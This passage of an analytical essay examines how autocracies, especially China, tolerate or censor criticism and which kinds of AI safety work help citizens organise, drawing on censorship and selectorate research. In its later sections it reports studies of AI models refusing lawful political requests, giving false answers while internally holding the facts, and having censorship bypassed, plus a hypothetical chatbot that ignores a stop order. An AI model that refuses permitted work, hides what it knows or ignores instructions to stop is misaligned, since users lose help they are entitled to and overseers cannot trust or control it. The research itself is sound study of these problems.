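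They first estimated the yearly risk of a revolution and of a coup from factors such as the leader's health, time in office, recent protest and economic growth. Then they compared these risks with changes in the size of the winning coalition over three years, using 7,269 observations from 162 countries. A 10-percentage-point higher risk of revolution was associated with an increase in coalition size of about 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the same difference in coup risk was associated with a decrease of about 0.037. Actual revolutions had no clear average effect on coalition size.

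Leaders who feared the public therefore tended to liberalise, and those who feared their own supporters tended to purge. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith did not test coordination goods separately, but two of the four parts of their coalition measure concern the freedom of opposition parties, which is close to the right to organise. The result makes it hard to argue that autocrats normally respond to popular threats with restrictions. Because the study does not include free resources, it does not show whether rulers with oil respond differently.

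How firmly a government is established may explain some of the variation. *Buying Support and Buying Time* (Bell 2011) tracked 15 public goods as governments consolidated. New autocracies, which were still vulnerable to the excluded majority, supplied more of most goods than new democracies did. As these autocracies consolidated, they generally cut back, and civil liberties and political freedoms deteriorated. On this account, a new autocrat may provide public goods to gain time, then withdraw the politically dangerous ones once the police and the army are reliable.

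### Is coalition size doing the work?

Clarke and Stone criticize the statistics in *The Logic of Political Survival*, the 2003 book that set out selectorate theory at length. Countries with large coalitions are usually democracies, and the book's measures of coalition size and democracy have a correlation of about 0.8. To find out which of the two mattered, the book controlled only for the part of the democracy score that coalition size and the size of the selectorate could not predict.

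This attributes to coalition size any effect it shares with democracy. Clarke and Stone prove that the resulting estimate for coalition size is the same as if the equation had left out democracy. For example, the book found that going from the smallest to the largest coalition raised government spending by 2.3 per cent of the economy. With the actual democracy and income figures in the equation, the same change lowered spending by 4.5 per cent.

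Clarke and Stone recalculated 70 estimates. Of these, 28 were no longer statistically significant and another five were significant in the opposite direction. The original method had exaggerated the effect in 64 cases. The apparent benefit to life expectancy was more than four times too large. The effect on civil liberties, the book's nearest equivalent to coordination goods, shrank by at least 95 per cent.

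Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues replied in *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008), accepting that the method was wrong but not that the theory was. They ran new tests that controlled for the parts of democracy not included in coalition size. Coalition size had a significant effect in the predicted direction on 28 of 31 public and private goods, and it explained more of the variation than the other parts of democracy did for 25 of them.

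The dispute is hard to settle because the measure of coalition size comes largely from the same data as the democracy score. The answer therefore depends on which parts of democracy one treats as a rival explanation. Civil liberties are especially hard to classify, because a country without them rarely counts as a democracy. Still, the reply does not vindicate the book's original estimates, and the book's figures for literacy and life expectancy are several times too large.

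The 2009 regressions do not use the faulty method, but each measures institutions by either coalition size or a democracy score, not both, and the two measures give similar results. The regressions therefore cannot show that coalition size matters apart from democracy. The more modest claim, that oil is associated with fewer freedoms in autocracies but not in democracies, does not require separating the two.

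Arena and Nicoletti (2014), in *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision*, argue that the core assumptions of selectorate theory do not clearly imply that leaders with large coalitions will rely on public goods. That result depends on particular modelling choices which, they say, the assumptions do not justify. Such leaders may instead provide club goods, which benefit everyone in one group but exclude others. For instance, a government could win an election by subsidising farmers and pensioners while doing nothing for the rest of the country.

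If Arena and Nicoletti are right, democracies will not necessarily supply more AI safety for everyone just because their leaders need more votes. They might protect well-organised groups, such as actors worried about digital copies of their faces, and neglect other people. The objection is much weaker against the claim that autocrats fear coordination goods, because a free press can help an opposition organise whether or not elected leaders provide many public goods.

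### China does not live off oil

China seems to fit the theory badly. Its government taxes a large and productive economy, and Bueno de Mesquita and Smith write that leaders in this position cannot easily suppress coordination goods and are likely to liberalise under pressure. But Bueno de Mesquita and Downs present China as a leading example of a country that grew rapidly while suppressing these goods.

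The conflict is partly one of emphasis. In the numerical illustration from *Political Survival*, a ruler who restricts public goods has a total revenue of about 77,300 units, of which free resources provide 1,000, or 1.3 per cent. Restriction is still the better response for coalition sizes between 39 and 494. Plentiful oil makes restriction more attractive, but rulers with small enough coalitions may choose it even if almost all of their revenue comes from taxes.

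A larger part of the conflict comes from the model having only one public good. Restricting it means cutting schools, roads and newspapers together, which would ruin a government that depends on taxes. China's government can build railways and train engineers while censoring political news. It loses some economic benefit from a free press, but far less than it would lose by closing the railways. The two-good example therefore fits China better, though it is only an illustration and nobody has estimated its numbers for a real country.

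Bell's findings support the same conclusion. The Communist Party has governed since 1949, and a long-established autocracy has less need to appease the public with political freedoms than a new one. China's governments also earn money from state-owned companies and from selling the right to use land. This income depends heavily on a healthy economy, so it is not a free resource in the way that oil is, though one could argue that it gives China more free resources than it seems to have.

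Tax revenue still matters. A government that depends on its companies for revenue has a strong reason to avoid restrictions that would hurt them. It would lose little revenue by banning an article about which official approved a dangerous AI model, but much more by banning the safety tests that companies need to sell reliable products.

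## Which criticism autocrats tolerate, and why

An article naming the official who approved a dangerous AI model would embarrass the government, but the ruler would also learn from it whom to replace. Such benefits to the ruler are the main reason to doubt that autocrats simply suppress whatever helps their critics. A ruler cannot inspect every mine, clinic and county office, and the officials who run them have good reason to hide their failures. If nobody outside the government is allowed to report on those officials, the ruler could learn of the failures after everyone else.

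### A ruler who hears only applause

In late 1989 Nicolae Ceauşescu, Romania's dictator, condemned unrest in another city in a speech from a balcony in Bucharest. Party officials had assembled the crowd, and he apparently expected it to cheer, as a crowd in the same square had in 1968. Instead people jeered, and within four days he and his wife were dead.

Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma*, use a simple model to explain how a ruler can be so badly informed. Popular rulers always receive public displays of support. Unpopular rulers sometimes receive them too, and more often under heavy repression, because frightened people pretend. Suppose a ruler has a 40 per cent chance of being popular. If an unpopular ruler would have only a 10 per cent chance of receiving a display of support, then receiving one raises the chance that the ruler is popular to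 87 per cent. If fear increases that 10 per cent to 80, a display raises the chance only to 45 per cent, so the ruler has learned almost nothing. The ruler must then either send out the security forces, perhaps for no reason, or take the risk that the support is fake.

But repression also makes the security forces easier for a ruler to use. In the model, a sufficiently repressive ruler sends them out whatever the crowd does, and survives. So an autocrat can do without honest information about public opinion if the police are effective enough, but the police are much less help in finding out that a governor has been falsifying harvest figures.

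### Using the press to watch officials

A ruler could ask a secret service to watch the governor. But in *Media Freedom, Bureaucratic Incentives, and the Resource Curse*, an early version of a well-known paper by three economists, secret services collude with the officials they are supposed to watch, and preventing this is expensive. A free press is harder to buy off because many people contribute to it, but it may also help citizens coordinate, which is a risk to the ruler.

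Egorov, Guriev and Sonin (2009) argue in *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* that whether a ruler does better by allowing a free press depends on natural resources. In an invented example, a free press raises tax revenue from 80 to 100 by making officials work harder, but it lowers the ruler's chance of staying in power from 95 to 85 per cent. A ruler who loses power gets nothing.

| Ruler's choice | Expected revenue without oil | Expected revenue with 200 units of oil income |
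|---|---|---|
| Censored press | 76 | 266 |
| Free press | 85 | 255 |

Without oil, the ruler does better with a free press. Oil income doesn't depend on how hard officials work, and it gives the ruler more to lose in a revolt, so in this example censorship becomes the better choice once oil income passes 90 units.

Egorov and colleagues tested the prediction using data on the same countries over time. They found that the media were less free in oil-rich economies, especially non-democratic ones, after controlling for income, democracy and the size of government. They also controlled for lasting differences between countries, in case oil countries had always had unfree media for some unrelated reason.

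Lower press freedom in oil-rich autocracies is limited evidence that rulers use the press to monitor officials. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's revolt model also predicts it, and that model doesn't include officials. Telling the two explanations apart requires looking at what a censored press may still print. If rulers want help with monitoring, we would expect them to allow stories about bad officials and block stories that help people organise.

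### Printing some of the bad news

Lorentzen (2014), in *China's Strategic Censorship*, models a government that permits investigative reporting on lower-level officials because this improves how they govern, but limits the amount so that readers do not discover how widespread discontent is. The more tense society is, the less reporting the government allows.

Suppose reporters find corruption in 60 of a country's 100 counties. If they publish all 60 stories, readers learn that corruption is widespread. If the censors allow only ten, readers can't tell whether there were ten cases or 60. Every corrupt official still has a one-in-six chance of exposure, which may be enough to frighten some of them into behaving. The government loses some of the deterrent but hides the total number of cases.

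In an extension of the model, more information from sources the government cannot control, such as the internet, may lead it to restrict newspapers further. In the example, if readers have already learned about eight counties online, the censors may let newspapers report on only two more.

On this account, rulers view a complete survey very differently from a single exposé, even if every entry in the survey would be harmless alone. They may tolerate an article about one company's unsafe AI model but not a ranking of every model that also names the office that approved each one.

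### Publishing data to frighten rivals

Some autocrats also publish information that makes revolts *more* likely. *Why do Autocrats Disclose* (2018) argues that this can help protect the leader from a coup, apart from any use in monitoring officials. Insiders who might remove the leader have to worry that the public will use the chaos to overthrow the whole regime. Citizens can coordinate more easily after a coup if they have good economic data and know that others have seen it, so publishing the data makes a coup more dangerous for the people planning it.

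In the model, disclosure raises the risk that a revolt will topple the regime, and infighting multiplies that risk. Suppose the risk is 5 per cent under secrecy and 10 per cent under disclosure, and a coup makes either four times as large. A leader who discloses accepts an extra 5 percentage points of risk in normal times, but rivals planning a coup now face a 40 per cent chance of losing everything, up from 20 per cent. A leader who fears colleagues much more than the public might well choose disclosure.

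The risk from the public is real, since earlier research that the paper builds on found that a one-standard-deviation increase in economic transparency went with a 38 to 61 per cent higher risk of democratisation. But in the paper's own data, leaders of more transparent autocracies were less likely to lose power in a coup. Personalist dictators and long-established leaders, who have less to fear from colleagues, were particularly unlikely to disclose economic data. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect openness from Xi Jinping, who has led China since 2012 and has no obvious rival. It also concerns national economic statistics, and AI test results could serve the same purpose only if a leader believed they could bring crowds onto the streets.

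### What Chinese censors deleted

The best-known evidence on what an autocracy lets people say comes from Chinese social media. Chinese censors mostly read posts by hand and needed up to a day to delete them, so King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, could collect posts before they were removed. Their software downloaded posts from 1,382 websites in the first half of 2011, then checked repeatedly which had disappeared. They analysed a random sample of 127,283 posts on 85 topics, from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a popular video game.

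Censors deleted about 13 per cent of all posts. The sensitivity of the topic mattered surprisingly little. They deleted 24 per cent of posts on the topics the researchers had rated most sensitive and 16 per cent on the least sensitive. The event people were discussing mattered more. King and colleagues found 87 sudden bursts of posts and traced each to an event. When the event involved collective action, the deletion rate was on average 27 percentage points higher during the burst than at other times. During bursts about government policy or other news, it was slightly lower than usual.

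Criticising the government made no measurable difference to whether censors deleted a post. In discussions of Ai Weiwei's arrest, protests in Inner Mongolia and a bombing in Fuzhou, they deleted around 80 per cent of posts, whether the posts attacked the government or defended it. In discussions of the one-child policy, corruption and food prices, they deleted around 10 per cent of either kind. They left up a post in which a blogger accused the government of Yulin, a city in Shaanxi, of shameless greed and said its officials all had mistresses.

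The censored category covered posts about any event that involved a protest or a crowd, a person who had organised one before, or the kind of nationalism that had led to protests. This is broader than the common summary, "criticism is allowed, calls to protest are not". After the Fukushima nuclear accident, for example, a false rumour that iodised salt protects against radiation sent people in Zhejiang province rushing to buy salt. Censors heavily deleted posts about the rush, although it had nothing to do with the government.

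Another case in the data is closer to AI safety. Battery factories had poisoned children with lead, hospitals refused to release the patients' test results, and in January 2011 villagers gathered at a factory to demand answers. Angry posts about the poisoning were among the most heavily censored in the study. A government might well want this information about a company's dangerous product, but people were already acting on it together.

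Censors tolerated other kinds of criticism, but they deleted criticism of censors at a high rate throughout the six months, whether or not there was a burst of posts.

### The posting experiment

Researchers who download published posts miss anything a website holds back before publication, so King, Pan and Roberts (2014) wrote their own posts for *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*. They opened two accounts on each of 100 social media sites and submitted 1,200 unique posts in three rounds between April and July 2013. They randomly assigned each account either to attack the government over a protest and support it over a policy, or to do the reverse. The same assistants wrote all the versions of a post, using the same keywords, so that differences in style would not affect the result.

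Writing about one of four collective action events raised the chance of censorship by about 20 to 40 percentage points. These events included a protest by villagers who said officials had underpaid them for land taken to build a golf course, and the funeral of a Tibetan woman who had set herself on fire. Taking the government's side made almost no difference to the chance of censorship, either for these events or for eight others, including a stock market crash and an investigation of a vice-governor.

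The experiment also showed that many posts disappear for no good political reason. Software on 66 of the 100 sites held at least some posts for review. It held 40 per cent of all submissions, and 63 per cent of those never appeared, so about a quarter of everything the researchers submitted disappeared at this stage. The keyword filters were so crude that they caught slightly more posts supporting the government than opposing it. Government-run sites used them most, probably because officials can lose their jobs for letting the wrong post through, while private sites need users.

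Compared with the 2013 study, this is much stronger evidence that collective action, and not something else about the posts, triggered deletion. But the posts were short and came from new accounts of unknown users, so they cannot show how the government would treat a well-known journalist, or an institute that published a critical report every month under its own name. King and colleagues also did not study arrests and threats, which they expected to matter most. A visit from the police may deter someone from writing even posts that the censors would have allowed.

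### Criticism by invitation

Chinese ministries and provincial governments regularly put draft policies online and ask for comments. *Is Consultation the New Normal* (2017) describes how the practice became established under Hu Jintao and continued with strong support from his successor, Xi Jinping. In *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019) found that many of the posts in King and colleagues' 2013 data coincided with these consultations. The data therefore mixed criticism the government had asked for with criticism it had not.

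Counting invited and uninvited criticism together can make criticism look safer than it is for uninvited critics. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 of 100 critical posts respond to an invitation. Censors delete 5 per cent of those 60, 20 per cent of the other 40, and 10 per cent of supportive posts. The overall deletion rate for criticism is then 11 per cent, about the same as for support, although uninvited critics are four times as likely as invited ones to lose their posts.

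Gueorguiev and Malesky reanalysed the data, studied censorship directives, and concluded that the original claim should be made more conservative but not rejected. The 2014 experiment answers part of their challenge, since some of its events, such as the stock market crash, were hardly consultations. Other events are less helpful, because criticising a vice-governor whom the authorities are already investigating is not very different from agreeing with the authorities.

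Public consultation can change policy. Brussee (2026), in *Public Consultation and Policy Change in China’s Cyber Governance*, found that public comments on China's draft rules for generative AI led to a drastic reversal, though the bureaucracy's preferences and internal complexity shaped the outcome more than public pressure did. An essay in the French magazine La Vie des idées (2026) describes such participation as a way for authoritarian governments to absorb information and defuse trouble without giving up control. The government chooses the subject and the closing date, and it can ignore the comments.

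Later research also suggests that the target of criticism matters more than the 2013 and 2014 results imply. Shao (2018), in *Dilemma of Criticism*, had about 60 Chinese media professionals judge hypothetical cases. They tended to tolerate complaints about the government's performance, such as failures to provide public goods, and to block challenges to the Communist Party's leading role. A report that combined the two was far more likely to face censorship. The sample is small, and the participants' survey answers may differ from what they do at work. Still, they know the system from the inside, and professional media have much larger audiences than the accounts in the posting experiment.

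Censorship methods have also changed. Tai (2014), in *China's Media Censorship*, read 1,403 secret directives from the propaganda authorities and found that, over the years, the authorities banned fewer reports and told the media how to present more of them. Widmer (2023) notes that much modern censorship works like a tax, making readers spend more time or money to find important information. If so, counting deleted posts understates censorship. An AI audit, for example, could stay online for years where almost nobody would see it.

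### Companies with friends in government

How safe it is to criticize a company depends on the company. *Censorship, the Media, and the Market in China* (2020) describes "economic censorship", in which state-owned enterprises and large private firms press the state to suppress negative reports or pay the media to drop them. The authorities have also arrested people for reporting bad economic news.

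This can happen even when the ruler does not fear revolt, because a firm wants to protect its sales and an official who has promoted the firm wants to avoid looking foolish. The ruler may lose from the arrangement, because it hides problems the ruler would have wanted to know about. In AI, outsiders could therefore probably criticise a small app developer more safely than a national champion.

### Can machines replace critics?

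A ruler who could get reliable information from a machine would have less need to tolerate people who ask awkward questions. China's air pollution monitors are a good test of this. Local officials used to control the readings from their cities, even though their careers depended partly on clean air. In the early 2010s the central government automated the stations, which then sent their readings directly to Beijing and the public in real time.

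*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared the readings just before and just after the switch. Cities automated on different days, which allowed 654 separate comparisons. Reported levels of PM10, a measure of small particles in the air, rose by 35 per cent immediately and stayed higher, because the old figures had been about a quarter too low. Underreporting was worse in poorer and more polluted cities. Online searches for face masks and air filters increased after automation, presumably because people now knew how polluted their air was.

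This is a large improvement, and no newspaper or campaign group had to supervise it. An autocracy also published accurate, unflattering data about its own cities. But the central government had already decided to fight pollution, and the data mainly embarrassed local officials.

The machines did not end cheating either. In 2016 environmental officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton yarn into monitoring equipment to make the air look cleaner, and a court convicted them the following year. Someone still has to check the machines, and that person can have the same reasons to lie as the officials the machines replaced.

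Disease reporting is harder to automate. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an online system that let hospitals report infections directly to the national health authorities, so that local officials could not hide an outbreak. When patients in Wuhan fell ill with an unknown pneumonia in December 2019, the system should have alerted the national authorities. According to a *New York Times* investigation in March 2020, hospitals instead deferred to local health officials, who kept cases out of the system. The national authorities learned of the outbreak after somebody leaked two internal documents online.

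On 30 December Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, warned former classmates in a private chat group about patients with what looked like SARS. Four days later the police made him sign a statement that he had spread falsehoods and disturbed public order. The government did not publicly confirm that the virus was spreading between people until 20 January, and it locked down the city on the 23rd. Li caught the virus and died in February. In March, after an investigation by the central government, the Wuhan police withdrew the reprimand and apologised.

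The central government blamed only local officials, but it also chose to withhold information from the public. Documents later obtained by the Associated Press show that on 14 January the head of the National Health Commission privately told provincial officials that the situation was severe. The central government had the information it needed by then, but it did not tell the public for six more days.

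The results differed largely because of what each system had to detect. Regulators already knew that PM10 was harmful and how to measure it. Nobody had a test for the new virus in December 2019, so the first warning had to come from a doctor who noticed something odd and told other people. AI has hazards of both kinds. A regulator can automatically test whether a model gives instructions for making a known poison. It is much harder to write a test for a failure nobody has thought of, and a researcher who happens to find one may be in much the same position as Li.

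### A refined prediction

Autocrats are likely to permit some independent scrutiny of AI, so long as the critics report to higher authorities, target companies or local officials, and stay unorganised. This refines the simpler prediction that autocrats suppress such scrutiny.

The evidence for the last condition is the strongest, because it includes a randomised experiment. A researcher who posts a criticism is in less danger than one who builds a network of people to act on it. The condition about targets has weaker support. Lorentzen's model and Shao's survey both suggest that local failures are safer to discuss than the leadership. But King and colleagues found many surviving posts that attacked the whole political system, and powerful companies can also get protection from criticism. Reporting upward means that the government sees the findings and can stop them from spreading, but it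 does not require secrecy, as the pollution readings show.

An AI audit could therefore stay public in China if a single laboratory published it, the regulator had no objection and it criticised a company's model. This could explain why some Chinese researchers can evaluate AI models in public. The same findings would be much more likely to be censored if they named the central officials who had approved the model. Those officials may also be unusually able to protect themselves from criticism, because the Cyberspace Administration of China, which drafted the generative AI rules that Brussee studied, also oversees online content. King and colleagues found that the only criticism censors always tried to delete was criticism of the censors themselves.

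The refined prediction is easier to defend than the simple one, which is partly a weakness. If an audit disappears, a defender can always say that it was too organised or that its target was too important. As with coordination goods, researchers therefore have to classify the criticism before they know what happened to it, here by its target, organisation and relationship to the regulator. Regular publication of independent audits that named senior regulators would count heavily against the prediction, as would routine suppression of modest technical criticism of small companies.

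Tolerance should also change with events. If Lorentzen is right, a government allows less reporting when society is tense, and in the lead-poisoning case censors suppressed discussion of a safety problem once its victims had gathered. Censors might allow a published test of an AI model in a quiet month but remove it after the model had hurt people, when it would be most useful to the public.

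## Which kinds of AI safety work help citizens organise

Three questions help sort AI safety work before anyone looks at how a ruler has treated it. Who receives the finding? Could the finding help people discover that they share a grievance against the government, or act on one? How much safety would people lose if only the developer and the state saw it?

How far a piece of AI safety work is a coordination good depends on who receives it and what the grievance is. A ruler who chooses secrecy gives up some safety, so the amount of safety lost helps predict whether a ruler will make that choice.

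### Two critics of delivery algorithms

In September 2020 the Chinese magazine Renwu reported that the food delivery apps Meituan and Ele.me gave riders so little time that they ran red lights to avoid fines for lateness. According to *How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* (Sheehan and Du, 2022), the article had more than 3 million views on the social network Weibo within a month, and state media reprinted it. In July 2021, seven government bodies told the platforms to stop using the "strictest algorithm" to judge riders.

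Chen Guojiang, a delivery rider in Beijing, also exposed an algorithm when he made a video in early 2021 showing that Ele.me's app stopped sending orders to riders who were about to earn a holiday bonus. According to Global Voices' *China pledges to improve conditions of delivery workers* (2021), the police arrested him that February, and he faced up to five years in prison for "picking quarrels and provoking troubles". Chen ran 16 chat groups with thousands of members, and one of his earlier groups had organised a strike.

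Both findings were public, and both embarrassed a company more than the government. But Chen, unlike Renwu with its readers, had members who could all stop work on the same day. A finding can therefore be a much stronger coordination good when it comes from somebody who can organise the people it angers.

The comparison is imperfect because Renwu belongs to a state publishing house and its article appeared just as the government was turning against big technology companies. Still, the police had detained Chen for 26 days after the 2019 strike, long before his video. William Nee of the campaign group Chinese Human Rights Defenders said in The China Project's *In China, delivery workers struggle against a rigged system* that the authorities particularly targeted people who could organise and mobilise workers.

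### What secrecy costs

The best evidence on how much secrecy reduces people's safety comes from research on pollution. In *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* (Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues, 2024), volunteers spent eight months complaining about Chinese factories that broke emissions limits. The government already published hourly readings from 24,620 large polluters, so the complaints gave regulators no new information about who had broken the rules.

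The researchers randomly assigned factories to receive no complaints, private complaints to the regulator or the company, or public complaints on Weibo. Private complaints reduced violations by about 25 per cent. Public complaints, with almost the same wording, reduced them by more than 60 per cent, which is more than twice the reduction.

A complaint on Weibo normally got less than one like or share. When the researchers added ten of each, the chance of an on-site investigation rose by nearly 65 per cent. The abstract of *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?* suggests this was because public complaints seemed to make regulators care less about economic growth and more about avoiding unrest.

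This is a problem for a ruler who wants safety without political pressure from citizens, because the public complaints apparently worked better by making officials worry about what the public might do. The result may not carry over to AI, since the experiment dealt with known violations of fixed limits and the central government had encouraged people to complain. A competent AI regulator who wanted to act might lose much less by working in private. But more than a third of the monitored factories still broke the rules in 2019, even though the pollution regulators had nearly all the information they needed.

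### Sorting ten activities

The ratings below are rough judgements about each activity in its usual form.

| Activity | Who usually receives the finding | Help to people organising against the government | Safety lost if only the developer and the state see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend | Other researchers and developers | Very little | Moderate, because other developers cannot use it |
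| Misuse filters | The developer | None, and some filters hinder organising | Little, since publishing the details can help attackers |
| State pre-release tests | The regulator and the developer | Very little | Little, if the state acts on the results |
| Confidential incident reports | The regulator | Very little | Little, if the regulator passes on the lessons |
| Public incident databases | Anyone | Some, especially if they show a pattern of official failure | Moderate |
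| Whistleblower protection | A regulator, a court or the press, depending on the law | Strong if it covers the press, weak otherwise | Large if the regulator is part of the problem |
| Published third-party audits | The public, often in shortened form | Weak if they name a company, stronger if they name officials | Moderate |
| Audits of surveillance or political bias | The public | Strong | Nearly all, because the state causes the harm |
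| Court claims | The court, both sides and often the public | Moderate, but strong if many victims sue together | Moderate |
| Investigative journalism | The public | Strong if it concerns officials | Large if officials are hiding the problem |

Misuse filters have the most surprising rating, because people usually think of them as just safety measures. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked ten AI models for help with lawful, peaceful political activities, varying only where the activity took place, whether it involved organising people, and whether it supported the government.

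In English, four models from Chinese companies refused 60 per cent of requests to organise people and 33 per cent of requests to express an opinion. Even when the requests supported the government, they refused 54 per cent of those to organise and 24 per cent of those to express an opinion. One of the models, Kimi, gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city but refused to help with petitions in Chinese cities. Models from American companies refused far less often, but they also refused organising requests (15 per cent) more than opinion requests (under 1 per cent).

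Liu and colleagues could not show that Chinese regulation caused the difference. Whatever the cause, a filter that refuses to help with a petition makes it harder for citizens to organise. Such refusals are also harder to study than ordinary censorship because only the user sees them, whereas researchers can count deleted posts.

Confidential reporting can be defended on safety grounds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which keeps reports confidential so that people are less afraid to make them. NASA runs it on behalf of the aviation regulator. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), European aviation law requires people to report, but also requires names to be removed and protects those who report from punishment.

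But an aviation authority can keep a pilot's name secret and still warn every airline about a faulty engine. An autocrat who cites aviation as a reason for keeping AI incidents secret would be copying the confidentiality without the warnings. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that aviation separates airlines, regulators and accident investigators. Without such a separation, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

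Anyone can submit an incident to the two main public databases of AI failures. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) counted 905 entries in one and 657 in the other in May 2024. One entry, about a helpline chatbot that advised people with eating disorders to diet, is no threat to any government. But two hundred entries about wrongly cancelled welfare payments could be, because people who had each blamed bad luck could see that the same ministry had failed them all. These databases are weaker than their aviation equivalents. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that volunteers and other members of the AI community built them, without the specialist investigators that aviation has.

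In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose giving outside auditors deep access to a company's confidential information. The company's board, and sometimes a regulator, would get the full report, while the public might get a shortened version. A ruler could make the audit a confidential state report by banning the public version, which would barely change the auditors' work.

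Audits of political bias are much harder to make safe for a ruler. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia about political figures, in six languages. They found refusals or omissions in every group, mostly tailored to the company's home audience. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the private reasoning of DeepSeek, a Chinese model, differed most from its final answers on politically sensitive prompts, particularly those that mentioned the Chinese government or used mobilising language. A confidential report to a state would not protect anyone if that state had ordered the omissions.

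### Hard cases

Interpretability tools, which let researchers examine a model's internal workings, can help both auditors and censors. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied Chinese models that often gave false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests. The models sometimes answered correctly, so they evidently contained the facts. The researchers trained a simple detector on a model's internal activity while it processed true and false statements on unrelated subjects. The detector could then identify many of the false political answers.

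A censor could use the same kind of detector to catch *true* answers before the user sees them. Ball and Hackemann (2026) argue more generally in *Position* that alignment methods will serve any purpose, so it matters who chooses the values. A ruler could easily fund the detector, which is close to an ordinary public good, while banning a published list of what a model hides, which is a coordination good.

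Whether labels on AI-generated content help citizens organise depends partly on what the labels reveal. If fake videos reliably carry a label, people have more reason to believe an unlabelled video of police beating a protester, which helps an opposition. But if the label also contains a hidden code identifying the user, it helps the police find whoever made a satirical cartoon of the president. Officials could also order a platform to label genuine footage as AI-generated to discredit it. A labelling law could protect people from fraud and still either help or harm an opposition, depending on technical details that most citizens will never read.

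Outsiders who can download a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can study and change the model without the developer's permission. *R1dacted* (2025) presents more than 10,000 prompts that DeepSeek's R1 model censored, and reports that a simple trick got around most of the censorship. Dissidents could run an altered model on their own computers, where no company would see their questions. But criminals could remove the filters that block help with weapons in the same way, so a ruler would also have a genuine safety reason to restrict the weights.

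The weights can also carry censorship abroad. *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026) describes a Ugandan chatbot, built on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, that repeats Beijing's preferred account of China and softens criticism of Uganda's own government. Overall, downloadable weights are probably a fairly weak coordination good, because running a large model takes skill and equipment, and neighbours don't see the truthful answers one person gets on a laptop.

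Finally, suppose outside researchers find in a test that a company's model gives useful help with growing a dangerous virus. The details could help an attacker, so the researchers would sensibly send them to the company and the state and publish only a summary. An autocrat has little political reason to suppress that summary, because it embarrasses the company but mobilises nobody. If censors deleted it to protect the company's share price, this suppression of independent scrutiny would not support the theory that rulers suppress scrutiny because it helps people organise.

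### Two meanings of control

State control of AI means that a government decides what AI systems may say and who may build or use them. Human control of AI means people can correct or stop a system. Either can exist without the other. A chatbot might refuse to discuss Tiananmen but keep deleting files after its user told it to stop. Another might write jokes about the president but stop whenever its user told it to.

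Political control is easy to miss when it is described as AI safety. In December 2024, leading Chinese AI companies signed a safety pledge, which some Western observers took as a sign that the companies shared Western worries about catastrophic risks. In 2025, Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group, urged caution about this interpretation. China's official AI safety standards put violations of "core socialist values" at the top of their list of risks. A set of sample test questions connected with the standards treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

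Colville is right that a promise to make AI "safe" may include a promise to censor it. But the companies may still worry about losing control of their systems, since the two concerns are compatible. Evidence that a government censors chatbots is therefore a very poor guide to whether it is preventing loss of control.

Human control of AI can also strengthen a ruler. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, but an AI system that reliably followed its operator's orders would not refuse. A dictator would therefore have good reason to pay for research on making AI obedient. The research might reduce the risk of an AI disaster for everyone while also making the dictator harder to remove.

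### The argument and its weak points

The case for expecting autocrats to fund some safety work and suppress the rest has five premises:

1. Rulers restrict what helps their opponents when restriction is cheap.
2. Much AI safety work does not help opponents.
3. That work also protects the ruler.
4. Independent scrutiny does help opponents.
5. AI can be safe enough without independent scrutiny.

The premise that restriction does rulers little harm has an obvious problem, because rulers need critics to tell them about bad officials and companies, as the Renwu article did. Counting this lost information as part of the harm solves most of the problem. It is harder to explain why companies restrict so much content that helps nobody organise. Liu and colleagues found that the Chinese models refused 42 per cent of requests that criticised a government without trying to organise anyone. When asked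 to classify such requests, three of the four models correctly labelled them as non-mobilising 95 per cent of the time, so the refusals were not due to an inability to tell the difference.

One possible explanation is that companies expect more trouble for allowing forbidden content than for refusing harmless content. Liu and colleagues could not rule out other explanations, such as the models' training data. If companies are being cautious for this reason, a Chinese laboratory might drop a harmless audit without being ordered to. The premise would then describe what the ruler wants more accurately than it describes what happens.

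The second premise holds for a great deal of safety work, so long as the state or a company employs the people doing it. One could object that even dull safety research lets researchers meet, learn to trust each other and acquire expertise that they could later use against the government. This is a reasonable worry about independent institutes, but a much weaker one about a company engineer who improves a misuse filter, or a state laboratory whose director owes the job to the ruling party.

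The third premise is easy to believe about cyberattacks, since a ruler needs the power grid as much as anyone. It also makes sense for loss of control, since a ruler has no reason to want an AI system that nobody can shut down. The World Internet Conference recommends that, where AI could do widespread and irreversible harm, developers test for dangerous abilities before release and remain able to shut the system down.

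But safety rules can slow down companies that provide tax revenue, weapons and national prestige. The whole world benefits from preventing a global disaster, while the country that restrains its companies bears the losses. A ruler might sensibly leave the problem to others, and elected leaders face much the same temptation. This objection is strong for distant or global dangers but weak for fraud and hacking at home, so an autocrat would probably fund filters more readily than research on loss of control.

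The fourth premise is false as it stands, because the virus test is independent scrutiny but does not help an opposition. Neither do most published tests of whether models make things up or write insecure code. Rulers may fear the institution more than the report, since an institute that tests models for help with viruses this year could examine police facial recognition next year. But that fear could explain the suppression of almost anything, so defending the premise this way would require separate evidence, such as a government closing independent institutes while letting state universities publish the same results. Without such evidence, the premise should cover only scrutiny that exposes officials or the state's own use of AI, or that brings victims together.

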